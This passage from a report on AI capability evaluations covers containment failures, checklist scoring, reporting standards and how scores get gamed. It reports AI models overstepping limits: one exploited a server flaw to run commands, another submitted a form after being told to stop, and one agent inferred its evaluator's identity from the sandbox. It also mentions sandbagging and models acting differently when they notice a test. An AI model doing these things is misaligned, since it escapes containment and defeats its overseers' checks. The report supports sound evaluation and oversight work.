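OpenAI now requires monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools for anything else. OpenAI has removed potentially vulnerable shared services and redesigned its network so that breaking into one part should not by itself open a path to the internet. It is also using its own models to continuously test these boundaries with simulated attacks. In September, a month after OpenAI announced these measures, a network misconfiguration still gave a model in training limited internet access, which led to the 11-day pause. A team therefore can't rely on a check it made before the last change to the network.

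AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed its test designs, and could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Its evaluators must now justify internet access instead of having it by default. AISI is also adding checks that a model can solve each task by the intended route.

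Anthropic went further in October, after finding that the problem extended beyond cyber tests. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that one Claude model encountered an error in a university's scientific analysis tool and exploited a flaw to run commands on the server. Another submitted an online form despite being told to stop before that step. Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, and it dropped some public tests or moved them offline. Its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases, but they were again tested on known examples.

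Irregular disabled the faulty evaluation, expanded its manual reviews and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also recommends rechecking every fictional name before each run, because someone may have registered it since the last one.

There is less published guidance on containment than on scoring. AISI's sandboxing guidelines recommend fitting the sandbox to the test. The framework from Hurel and colleagues includes a matrix that matches types of access to security risks, but it mainly addresses theft, tampering and misuse by adversaries, so it is more useful for securing a model against outsiders than for containing it. Irregular has promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations securely, and on 12 October AISI set out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need.

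### Realism against isolation

The main drawback of isolation is that it may hide what a model can do. Real attackers use the internet to look up vulnerabilities, download tools and gather information about their targets. Irregular argues that some scenarios lose their purpose without internet access. An isolated test therefore tends to give a lower score, which makes false reassurance more likely. In the earlier example, a clean result from a test with 90% sensitivity left a 2.4% chance that the model was dangerous. If isolation cut the sensitivity to 70%, that chance would be 7%.

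The size of this loss depends on the claim. If the team wants to know whether a model can find an unknown flaw in a program, it can usually supply the program and the tools in advance. Isolation then also keeps the model from looking up the answer, which is largely what OpenAI's agents went online to do. The loss is greater if the claim concerns a whole campaign against an organisation, including research on its staff and public websites.

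Evaluators can recover some realism by giving the model a fixed set of tools or access to a short list of approved sites. They can also simulate the internet, as AISI did for Astra. This let AISI observe complete attacks without touching a live system. AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently as a result.

Small details in a sandbox can reveal who is running it. In an earlier experiment, AISI blocked an agent's outside connections except for those it needed to reach language models. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the team's research, partly from domain names in the network settings. Such details could help a model attack the evaluator, and the model can also recognize from them that it is being tested. Removing them makes the environment safer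 and more realistic.

Another option is to leave some safeguards on. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found the rate could fall more than 100-fold with the harness and system prompt it uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't say how these safeguards affected the model's score. A team could find out by running tasks it can isolate completely, both with and without the safeguards. If the scores are similar, it can use the safeguards for tests that need some internet access. If the safeguards lower the score a lot, the team can keep the tests isolated and report their results as a lower bound.

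## Scoring the criteria

After these checks, a team knows which criteria it has met and must decide whether to go ahead with the evaluation. The decision can depend on how the team scores the criteria, because two scoring methods can rank the same evaluations in opposite orders. The obvious method is to count the criteria met.

### How a total can mislead

The simplest scorecard gives one point for each criterion an evaluation meets. Adding up the points assumes that every criterion matters equally and that meeting one can make up for missing another.

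Suppose reviewers use a 20-item scorecard for two planned tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon. The first team scores 95% because it meets every item except having a helpful-only model or another way around refusals. The second team has a helpful-only model but scores 75% because it misses five items about reporting, such as preparing a sample question to publish.

Test A is less ready, although its score is 20 points higher. Team B can fix its omissions when it writes the report, but team A has no helpful-only model, so it won't know whether a low result came from missing knowledge or from refusals. If a helpful-only model is a pass/fail requirement, test A fails whatever its total, and test B passes with a list of things to improve.

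The formula for a clean result shows how much the one missing item can matter. The earlier version assumed that the test never raises a false alarm. To drop that assumption, let c be the *specificity*, the probability that the test clears a harmless model. With p again as the chance of danger before the test and s as the sensitivity, the chance of danger after a clean result is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c].

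Suppose p is 10% and c is 95%. If test B has a sensitivity of 90%, a clean result leaves a 1.2% chance that the model is dangerous. If refusals reduce test A's sensitivity to 50%, a clean result leaves a 5.5% chance. Now suppose that releasing a dangerous model does 30 times as much harm as delaying a safe one. Delay is then better whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 31, about 3.2%, so a clean result would justify release after test B but not after test A. The five reporting items don't change either figure, but they would help outsiders judge whether the sensitivity is really 90%.

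A team can sometimes run a test despite a failed gate. If test A finds the capability, the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 10% to about 53%, which is enough reason to act. Team A could therefore run the test to look for warnings, as long as nobody treats a clean result as reassurance. But if the environment fails its containment gate, the team shouldn't run the test, because the run could do harm.

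### Weights and gates

A team might give the helpful-only item extra weight instead of making it a gate. If that item has weight w and the other 19 have weight 1, test A scores 19/(19 + w) and test B scores (14 + w)/(19 + w). Test B ranks higher only if w is more than 5, and a weight chosen this way works only for this pair of tests. If team B had missed seven reporting items, w would have to be more than 7.

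Weights are even less effective when several items are critical. Suppose 5 of the 20 items are critical and each has weight w. A test that misses one critical item and nothing else scores

(15 + 4w) / (15 + 5w),

which stays above 80% however large w is. If the pass mark is 80%, no weight can make that test fail. Weights are better suited to items that can partly replace one another, such as different kinds of evidence that a grader is accurate.

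Faults that hide a capability combine more like multiplication than addition. If refusals hide half of the dangerous abilities a test should find, and a small token budget hides 30% of the rest, the test's sensitivity is at most 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. Yet a team that misses only these two items on a 20-item checklist still scores 90%. Teams rarely know these fractions well enough to calculate a score from them, but even rough estimates can show that a high total is misleading.

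A team can choose its gates by imagining each criterion failing while all the others pass. A criterion should be a gate if its failure would make the run unsafe or leave the result unable to support the claim. The choice of gates therefore depends on the claim. For example, a helpful-only model is close to essential for showing that a model can't help make a weapon, but it is the wrong model for testing how well the released version refuses.

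### Partial credit in STREAM

Teams often meet a criterion only in part, so some scorecards give half marks. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for how a model report should describe its chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

| Category | Number of criteria | What the report should give |
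|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability and threat in question; results that would rule the danger in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and format of questions; how the developers made and checked the answer key; who or what graded the answers, how, and with what agreement |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Exact model version; active safeguards and attempts to bypass them; prompts, tools and budgets |
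| Model performance | 3 | Average or maximum scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human experts' qualifications, scores and working conditions, or a reason for having no human baseline and another point of comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion; evidence that would have changed it; a forecast; time available to consider the results; disagreements |

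No single evaluation has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For a test with one kind of grader and a human baseline, 23 criteria apply. For a multiple-choice test that needs no grader and has no human baseline, 19 apply.

Each criterion has a minimum and a further requirement for full credit. For a human baseline, the minimum is to report the number of participants and their qualifications. For full credit, the report must also explain how the developer recruited them and disclose any likely bias, such as taking every expert from one research group. On timing, a report meets the minimum if it includes some statement about how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and gets full credit if it gives a rough figure.

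Scorers who use STREAM as a rubric give 1 point for a satisfied criterion, 0.5 for a partly satisfied one and 0 otherwise. To earn the half point, a report generally has to meet all of the criterion's minimum requirements, and extra detail can't make up for a missing one. Scorers grade each evaluation separately on the first five categories, but can grade interpretation once for the whole report.

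Adding up half points assumes that two half-met criteria are worth as much as one fully met and one unmet. McCaslin and colleagues don't rely on that assumption for their overall verdict, because they consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion. They give half points to recognise sincere but incomplete efforts.

A rule that requires a report to satisfy every criterion will fail most reports. If a report had an independent 95% chance of satisfying each of 23 criteria, it would satisfy them all only about 31% of the time. Failing does little harm under a reporting standard, since readers can still use an incomplete report. A readiness review with 23 gates, however, would delay most tests, and teams would soon start asking for exceptions. With five gates at the same odds, about 77% of tests would pass.

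### STREAM applied to three reports

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses STREAM to assess the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed at the time.

Scores varied even within one report. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. For the best-described test in each, the Claude 4 report met 11 of 23 criteria and the Gemini report met 5 of 19. These counts treat partly and fully met criteria alike. If all 11 criteria for ProtocolQA were only partly met, its STREAM score would be 5.5 out of 20, or about 28%, rather than the 55% it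 would get if all 11 were fully met.

Reed and colleagues also looked at the best example of each criterion. Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one report, 8 were only partly met by even the best report, and 7 were not met by any. Those 7 included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. A developer that copied the best practice of all three companies would still fall short of STREAM's standard.

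One of the paper's examples shows how a missing detail can mislead readers. OpenAI's o3 report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden an improvement, and the report didn't explain how the format might affect the result. However, SecureBio didn't publish its recommendation until after the o3 report came out.

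The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. This comparison is flawed because the experts had taken the harder format of the virology test.

Three reports are too few to describe the industry, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed over time. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers far more material by filling in records automatically from public sources. It gives each benchmark a documentation score from 0 to 1 over 28 fields, with partial credit for incomplete fields, but assigns no grades or pass marks. The median score across 635 benchmarks was 0.107. Only 211 of them had a matching record in the database that supplies the descriptions,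 so the low median probably reflects gaps in that database as well as poor documentation.

### What a reporting score leaves out

McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can meet their standard even if the evaluation it describes is badly flawed. Suppose a developer tests a model with every safeguard on and makes no attempt to bypass them, and the model refuses 40 of 48 questions. If the developer discloses all this and explains that the team ran out of time, the report could earn full credit for the criterion on safeguards, although the model's low score is almost no evidence of what it can do. A two-line report would score close to zero even if the test it described was careful.

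A team can turn many STREAM criteria into readiness criteria by applying them to the test itself instead of the report. Under STREAM, a report should give the number of questions, name the model version, and disclose whether the developer compared an automatic grader with human graders. To judge readiness, the team would check whether there are enough questions to distinguish the score from the threshold, whether the claim covers that model version, and whether the grader is accurate enough on the rare successes. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist already includes many checks of this kind.

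Good reporting is valuable because outsiders can't judge a test without it. But reporting and readiness should have separate total scores, because otherwise a developer could make up for a weak test by describing it well.

### Ordered levels of assurance

A scorecard can also sort evaluations into ordered levels. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much confidence people can place in an outside audit of an AI company. A higher level doesn't mean a safer company, since an auditor could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

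| Level | Typical length and access | What it can detect | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; queries to several model versions, filters on or off, and limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice |
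| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least; grey-box access, safety documents, sample logs and staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine any process | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
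| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues think audits of frontier AI should reach at least AAL-1, and the leading companies should soon aim for AAL-2. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. Some of the authors work at organisations that assess models, including METR and Apollo Research, which could benefit from more demand for audits.

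The scheme makes it easy to state the limits of a clean result. In the sample conclusion for AAL-1, the auditor says it evaluated the model for three weeks through an API (a connection for sending queries to the model) and found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could instead say that it reproduced the company's own capability tests.

Ordered levels depend on the different kinds of evidence improving together, which may not happen in practice. SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with biological filtering at the API switched off. Access to several versions without the filter fits AAL-1, but the test was much shorter than the few weeks typical of that level. A strict reviewer would put it below AAL-1, while an average over the criteria might not. The short test still produced a useful warning, because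 the checkpoints exceeded all the human expert scores on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. It would have been much less informative if it had found nothing concerning.

These levels are also easy to confuse with the access levels AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues include the raw scores a model uses to choose each token at AAL-1, while Charnock and colleagues don't include token probabilities until AL2.

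A team could define levels of readiness in a similar way and tie each level to a claim. An evaluation at the lowest level might be good enough to look for warnings, one at the next level to support a clean result for ordinary attackers, and one at the highest level to test a model that might be sandbagging. Each level would need its own gates, and an evaluation that failed a gate would drop to the level below.

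### Whether scorers agree

If a score depends on who fills in the form, it reflects the scorer as much as the evaluation. To check for this, two people usually score the same items independently and compare their answers.

Suppose two scorers each answer "yes" to 14 of 20 items. They agree on 16 items (12 "yes" and 4 "no") and disagree on the other 4. Both give a total of 70%, so someone who saw only the totals would not see that they disagreed on any items.

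Even the 80% agreement is partly luck, since two people who say "yes" 70% of the time will often match by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If P is the share of items on which they agree and E is the share they would match by chance,

κ = (P − E) / (1 − E).

Here E, the agreement expected by chance, is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, so these scorers are only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The estimate is also very rough because there are just 20 items, and its 95% range runs from about 0.1 to above 0.9.

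Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every answer is the same. If each scorer said "yes" to 18 of 20 items and they agreed on 16, kappa would be slightly below zero. Teams should therefore also report the raw agreement. They should list the disputed items too, because a single disagreement about a gate could reverse the decision, while four about reporting may not matter.

Precise wording helps scorers apply criteria consistently. In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues ask for details such as the question-writers' experience, rather than asking whether a report describes how a test was developed. They had five people score two model reports with a draft of STREAM, then clarified it in response to the scorers' comments. In a study by Reuel and colleagues, two reviewers reached kappas of 0.865 to 0.895 when sorting 730 recommendations about evaluation practice into categories. That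 task is probably easier than judging whether elicitation was adequate, so readiness scorers are likely to agree less closely.

High agreement doesn't prove the scores are right, because two scorers can make the same mistake. Three people wrote the study that applied STREAM, and all three had also helped write STREAM itself. They knew what each criterion meant, but other scorers might find the wording less clear.

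### Disputed and unknown items

When scorers disagree, they should first find out why. If one scorer missed a document, that scorer can read it and correct the score. If they read the criterion differently, they need to reword it and rescore every evaluation. If they agree on the facts and the wording but still give different scores, they should record both views.

Reed and colleagues discussed their disagreements in meetings and settled the few that remained by majority vote. Majority voting is reasonable for a study of reporting, where a wrong half point does little damage, but it is riskier for a gate. If one of three scorers gives a specific reason to think the sandbox can reach the internet, the team should test the sandbox again, even if the other two are satisfied.

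Unknown items are harder to score, because an outsider often can't tell whether a developer skipped a step or just didn't report it. Suppose a review finds 12 items met, 3 missed and 5 unknown. Counting the unknowns as failures gives a score of 60%, while leaving them out gives 12 out of 15, or 80%. If the developer in fact met all five, the score would be 85%. Leaving unknowns out also rewards secrecy, because the developer could raise its score from 80% to 86% by hiding one of its three failures.

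It is better to report the range, here 60% to 85%, and list the unknown items. An unknown gate should count as unmet until someone supplies evidence. An item that doesn't apply should be excluded from the total, but the scorer should explain why it doesn't apply, since a developer could otherwise remove any item it expected to fail.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends sharing detailed threat models, in-depth methods and most elicitation details only within trusted networks, because publishing them could help someone misuse a model. Many experts wanted developers to publish more about elicitation, but the Forum found no consensus. The Forum does recommend publishing a sample question with any hazardous details removed, so security is a weak reason for the three reports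 to omit sample questions.

STREAM lets developers withhold sensitive information without losing credit if they share it with an independent party, such as a government AI institute. The developer must confirm this in the model report, and the independent party must provide a statement about what it saw. A readiness review can use the same rule, but the independent party should state whether the criterion was met as well as whether the information exists. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already do.

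### Who should score

The people who built an evaluation know it best, but pride in the work or pressure to meet a launch date may bias them toward approving it. One solution is for the team to gather the evidence and for two people outside the team to score it. At least one scorer should know the subject, because a statistician may not notice that a biology question is trivial.

Internal scorers may be enough for routine tests, but outside scorers matter more when the result will support a public claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Brundage and colleagues would tighten the independence rules as the assurance level rises. At AAL-1, auditors would disclose conflicts of interest. AAL-2 would add a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies, and AAL-3 would also bar the audited company from paying for the audit.

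The developer should still see a draft score, because outsiders make factual mistakes. Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising them. In a readiness review, the developer could submit missing evidence or correct an error, but the scorers would make the final decision and record every change.

Outside evaluators may have only a week with a model, so they can save time by having two people score only the gates and one person score the rest. They should do most of the scoring before the run, so that a welcome result doesn't make them more lenient. They can score some items, such as the number of refusals, only after the run, but they can do this from the transcripts before they learn whether the model crossed the threshold.

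## How checklists are gamed and come to measure what is easy

Independent scorers make a scorecard more trustworthy, but they can't stop it from changing how people work. Once a launch date or a public claim depends on a score, a team has a reason to raise the score, which can rise even if readiness doesn't improve. Sometimes people game the score, for example by wording a commitment so that it earns credit without binding anyone. A score can also mislead when nobody cheats, because people work on items that are quick to finish and easy to check, and neglect harder work that matters more. An audit may catch a false claim, but it will usually pass an honest team that has spent its time on the wrong items.

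### Goodhart's law

Both failures follow from Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In a 1975 remark about monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it.

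A checklist score is useful as long as it correlates with readiness. A team that documents its grader in detail has usually tested the grader too, so good documentation is a sign of a good test. But if the team writes the documentation only to earn the point, readers can infer little about the grader from it.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways a measure can fail to track its goal, based on work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In *regressional* cases, the measure and the goal are only loosely related, so the highest scores are partly due to luck. In *extremal* cases, a relationship that holds for ordinary scores fails for very high ones. In *causal* cases, raising the measure has no effect on the goal, such as when improving the paperwork doesn't make the grader more accurate. In *adversarial* cases, someone deliberately exploits the gap between the measure and the goal.

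A checklist can mislead even a team that isn't trying to game it, because raising the score doesn't necessarily improve the evaluation. Suppose a team has eight days to prepare and a checklist of 12 items worth one point each. Eleven items concern documentation and take half a day each, while the twelfth, strong elicitation, takes six days. If the team does all the documentation, it scores 92%. If it does the elicitation first, it has time for only four other items and scores 42%. A team that follows the scorecard will therefore skip the elicitation, and a low test result will then be very weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

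*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that harm is more likely if very large gaps are fairly common. The team in the example faces the strong form, because paperwork takes time away from elicitation.

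### How a safety policy earns its score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, one of the most detailed scorecards in the field, scores the safety policies of 12 companies. It is by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. Although it scores policies rather than planned tests, many of the tricks for gaming it would also work on a readiness checklist.

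The researchers used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance. Each company received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

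Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A policy that matched whichever company did best on each criterion would have scored 54%.

The researchers warn that their criteria measure whether a policy describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could earn credit for setting capability thresholds even if they were too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or for promising outside audits even if it then chose auditors who lacked expertise or independence. A high score therefore means a company has promised a lot on paper. The researchers note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model report, although its policy committed it to sharing evaluation results.

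### Ways to game a score

The easiest way to gain credit is to use vague wording. In many policies, a company "may consider" a step or will take it "as appropriate". The SaferAI researchers gave such phrases lower marks than firm commitments, so when xAI weakened its policy between February and August 2025, its score fell on several criteria. In the February version, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards by attacking them. In the August version, it said only that it might give outside testers unredacted copies of its publications. A simpler checklist that gave a point for any mention of outside testers would have credited both versions.

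A developer can also set a threshold that its models are unlikely to cross, or remove one they have crossed. xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyber capability. The final policy, published in August, left them out. xAI gave no clear reason for the change, so outsiders can't tell whether Grok 4 prompted it. A relative threshold can also be hard to cross. Meta's applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a threat scenario, so a rival's equally dangerous model could keep Meta's model below the threshold.

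Friendly assessors are harder to detect because they may score every item in good faith. G42, a technology company based in the United Arab Emirates, came third in the SaferAI study with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's policy. There is no sign that the scorers favoured G42, and they published their reasons for all 780 scores. But advisers who know the scoring criteria can help a client do well even if the scoring is fair.

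A company can also limit what an assessor may examine. Anthropic scored 75% on external audit because it committed to roughly annual outside reviews, but its policy restricted those reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor could therefore confirm that Anthropic had followed its procedure for testing a model, but not that the procedure could find a dangerous ability.

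Selective reporting can mislead even if every reported number is accurate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

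To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The 17-point gap was due to chance, but a company that could hide the lower score would have gained four places. Judging by the published error ranges, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they have a stake in the rules. The experiment with identical copies is still convincing because it doesn't depend on their opinion of the site.

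A developer that wants to show a model is safe would report its lowest score on a dangerous-capability test instead of its highest. If a model's true success rate is 50% and the developer runs ten separate tests of 100 tasks each, the lowest score will average about 42%. If the model counts as safe below 45%, the developer could usually find a score that qualifies.

Developers can also train a model towards a known test, which is their counterpart to reward hacking by a model. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. When that share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little. In a safety evaluation, a developer could train a model to refuse the published harmful prompts while it still answered slightly different ones.

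### When the easy items take over

The SaferAI scores also suggest how a checklist can reward the easiest improvements. A policy that copied the best company on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow board committees and audit functions from banking or nuclear power, whereas some methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet.

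Governance also offers the easiest points to gain, because the four groups have equal weights. A company with the median score in every group could raise its total from about 18% to 32%, almost level with OpenAI, by copying its competitors' governance commitments and without changing how it tests its models. Better governance is worth having, but someone who saw only the total might think the company had become better at finding dangerous capabilities.

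Outsiders who compare developers have a similar problem, because they can score only what they can see. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman compared how AI laboratories test for dangerous capabilities. He looked at which threats they covered, how they elicited capabilities, how much they published, and whether they shared access with outside evaluators. He ranked Google DeepMind first, OpenAI and Anthropic next, and Meta far behind, but endorsed this ranking only weakly. He left out the quality of the individual tests because he hadn't worked out which ones were good, so a laboratory with ten poor tests could outrank one with two excellent ones. He said that what the comparison left out might matter more than what it covered.

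Tests, like checklists, can come to measure what is easy when grading is automated. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a decision to automate can create "selection pressure" towards abilities that a machine can score easily. An expert may need an hour to judge whether a model's advice would rescue a failed laboratory procedure, while a program can grade a multiple-choice question on the same procedure instantly. If a team cuts its most expensive tests each time its budget is tight, it may be left with only tests of factual knowledge. The Network therefore wants evaluators to decide explicitly whether to automate, and to ask whether automation distorts the ability they set out to measure.

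Surveys of existing benchmarks are consistent with this worry. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that 28 of 40 agent benchmarks use fixed rules for scoring and that few give more weight to severe failures. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, in which 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on *convenience sampling*, the use of whatever material is easy to get. Of the 210 safety benchmarks reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), 81% test only known risks defined in advance and 79% rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates. These counts don't prove that designers chose the easy option, since fixed rules also make a test easier to repeat.

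### Safety scores that track general ability

Some safety tests are easy to improve on because scores rise as models become more capable in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common this was. They combined each model's results on 12 knowledge and reasoning benchmarks into a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation in those results for chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed.

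Many safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The correlation was 79% for MT-Bench, which researchers had used to measure alignment with human preferences, while ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of only about 68% with one another. A developer could therefore train a larger model, get a better score on MT-Bench and present this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", and it doesn't require any intent to deceive. A better score may reflect a real improvement, because a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes, but it is poor evidence that safety work caused the improvement.

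Later work suggests that the choice of scoring formula can matter as much as the choice of test. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what agents did and label each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time gets

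F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

On R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this strategy scores 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. The F1 scores also correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When Wang and colleagues measured how many safe records each model labelled correctly, the correlation fell to 0.16.

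Another of the benchmarks, AgentHarm, rates a model as safer the less of a harmful task it completes. Of the 18 models that had results on the three main benchmarks, the small Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score, but it recognised only 4% of the safe records on R-Judge. Lack of skill may explain part of its AgentHarm result, since a model that tries to do harm and fails also gets credit. A reviewer would miss all of these problems if the readiness item required only that the team run a recognised safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability, which a reviewer could easily check.

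### What happened with surgical checklists

Nobody has tested whether AI readiness checklists lead to better decisions. The best evidence on checklists comes from surgery, where researchers can count deaths and complications. Staff go through the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical safety checklist together to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation.

*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, including Toronto, New Delhi and Seattle. According to WHO's *Patient safety*, the researchers compared 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11% to 7%. These percentages imply about 56 deaths before and 32 after.

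Hospitals around the world adopted the surgical safety checklist, and a policy in Ontario encouraged all of the province's hospitals to use it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared results at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each one adopted the checklist, and found no significant improvement in deaths or complications. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* gives complication rates of 3.86% before and 3.82% after.

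The Ontario study was large enough to detect an effect like the one reported in 2009. NEJM Journal Watch reports that each period covered more than 100,000 procedures and that the death rate before adoption was 0.71%. If deaths had fallen by the same proportion as in the eight hospitals, there would have been about 330 fewer deaths per 100,000 procedures.

One explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without using the checklist properly. Hospitals reported their own compliance, and The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* describes an editorial in which Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted their figures. Another possibility is that the earlier gains came from a change in how teams worked together, which a policy can't produce by requiring a form. The eight hospitals improved even though their staff did not complete every item.

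The studies also differed in ways unrelated to how people used the checklist. The eight hospitals started with a complication rate almost three times as high as Ontario's, so they may have had more to gain. The 2009 researchers collected their data during the operations, while the Ontario team used administrative records, which may miss some complications. People who had helped introduce the checklist in Canada objected to the Ontario study's methods in an article published by Longwoods, though they had an interest in defending the programme.

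Later research hasn't settled the question. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results. In Ethiopia, *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist* linked use of the checklist to lower mortality. But well-run hospitals may be more likely to use a checklist and also lose fewer patients for other reasons.

The surgical evidence supports the fairly narrow conclusion for AI that a completed form is weak evidence that people did the work behind it, but it doesn't show that readiness checklists are useless. Many surgical items are simple reminders, whereas deciding whether elicitation was strong enough takes judgement. Gaming could also be a bigger problem in AI, because a developer may profit from a test that finds nothing, while surgeons have little to gain from a false tick. Hospitals can count deaths to see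 whether a checklist helps, but an AI developer runs few major evaluations a year, and most of the disasters these evaluations are meant to prevent have never happened. A worthless readiness checklist could therefore stay in use for years before anyone noticed.

### Countermeasures and their limits

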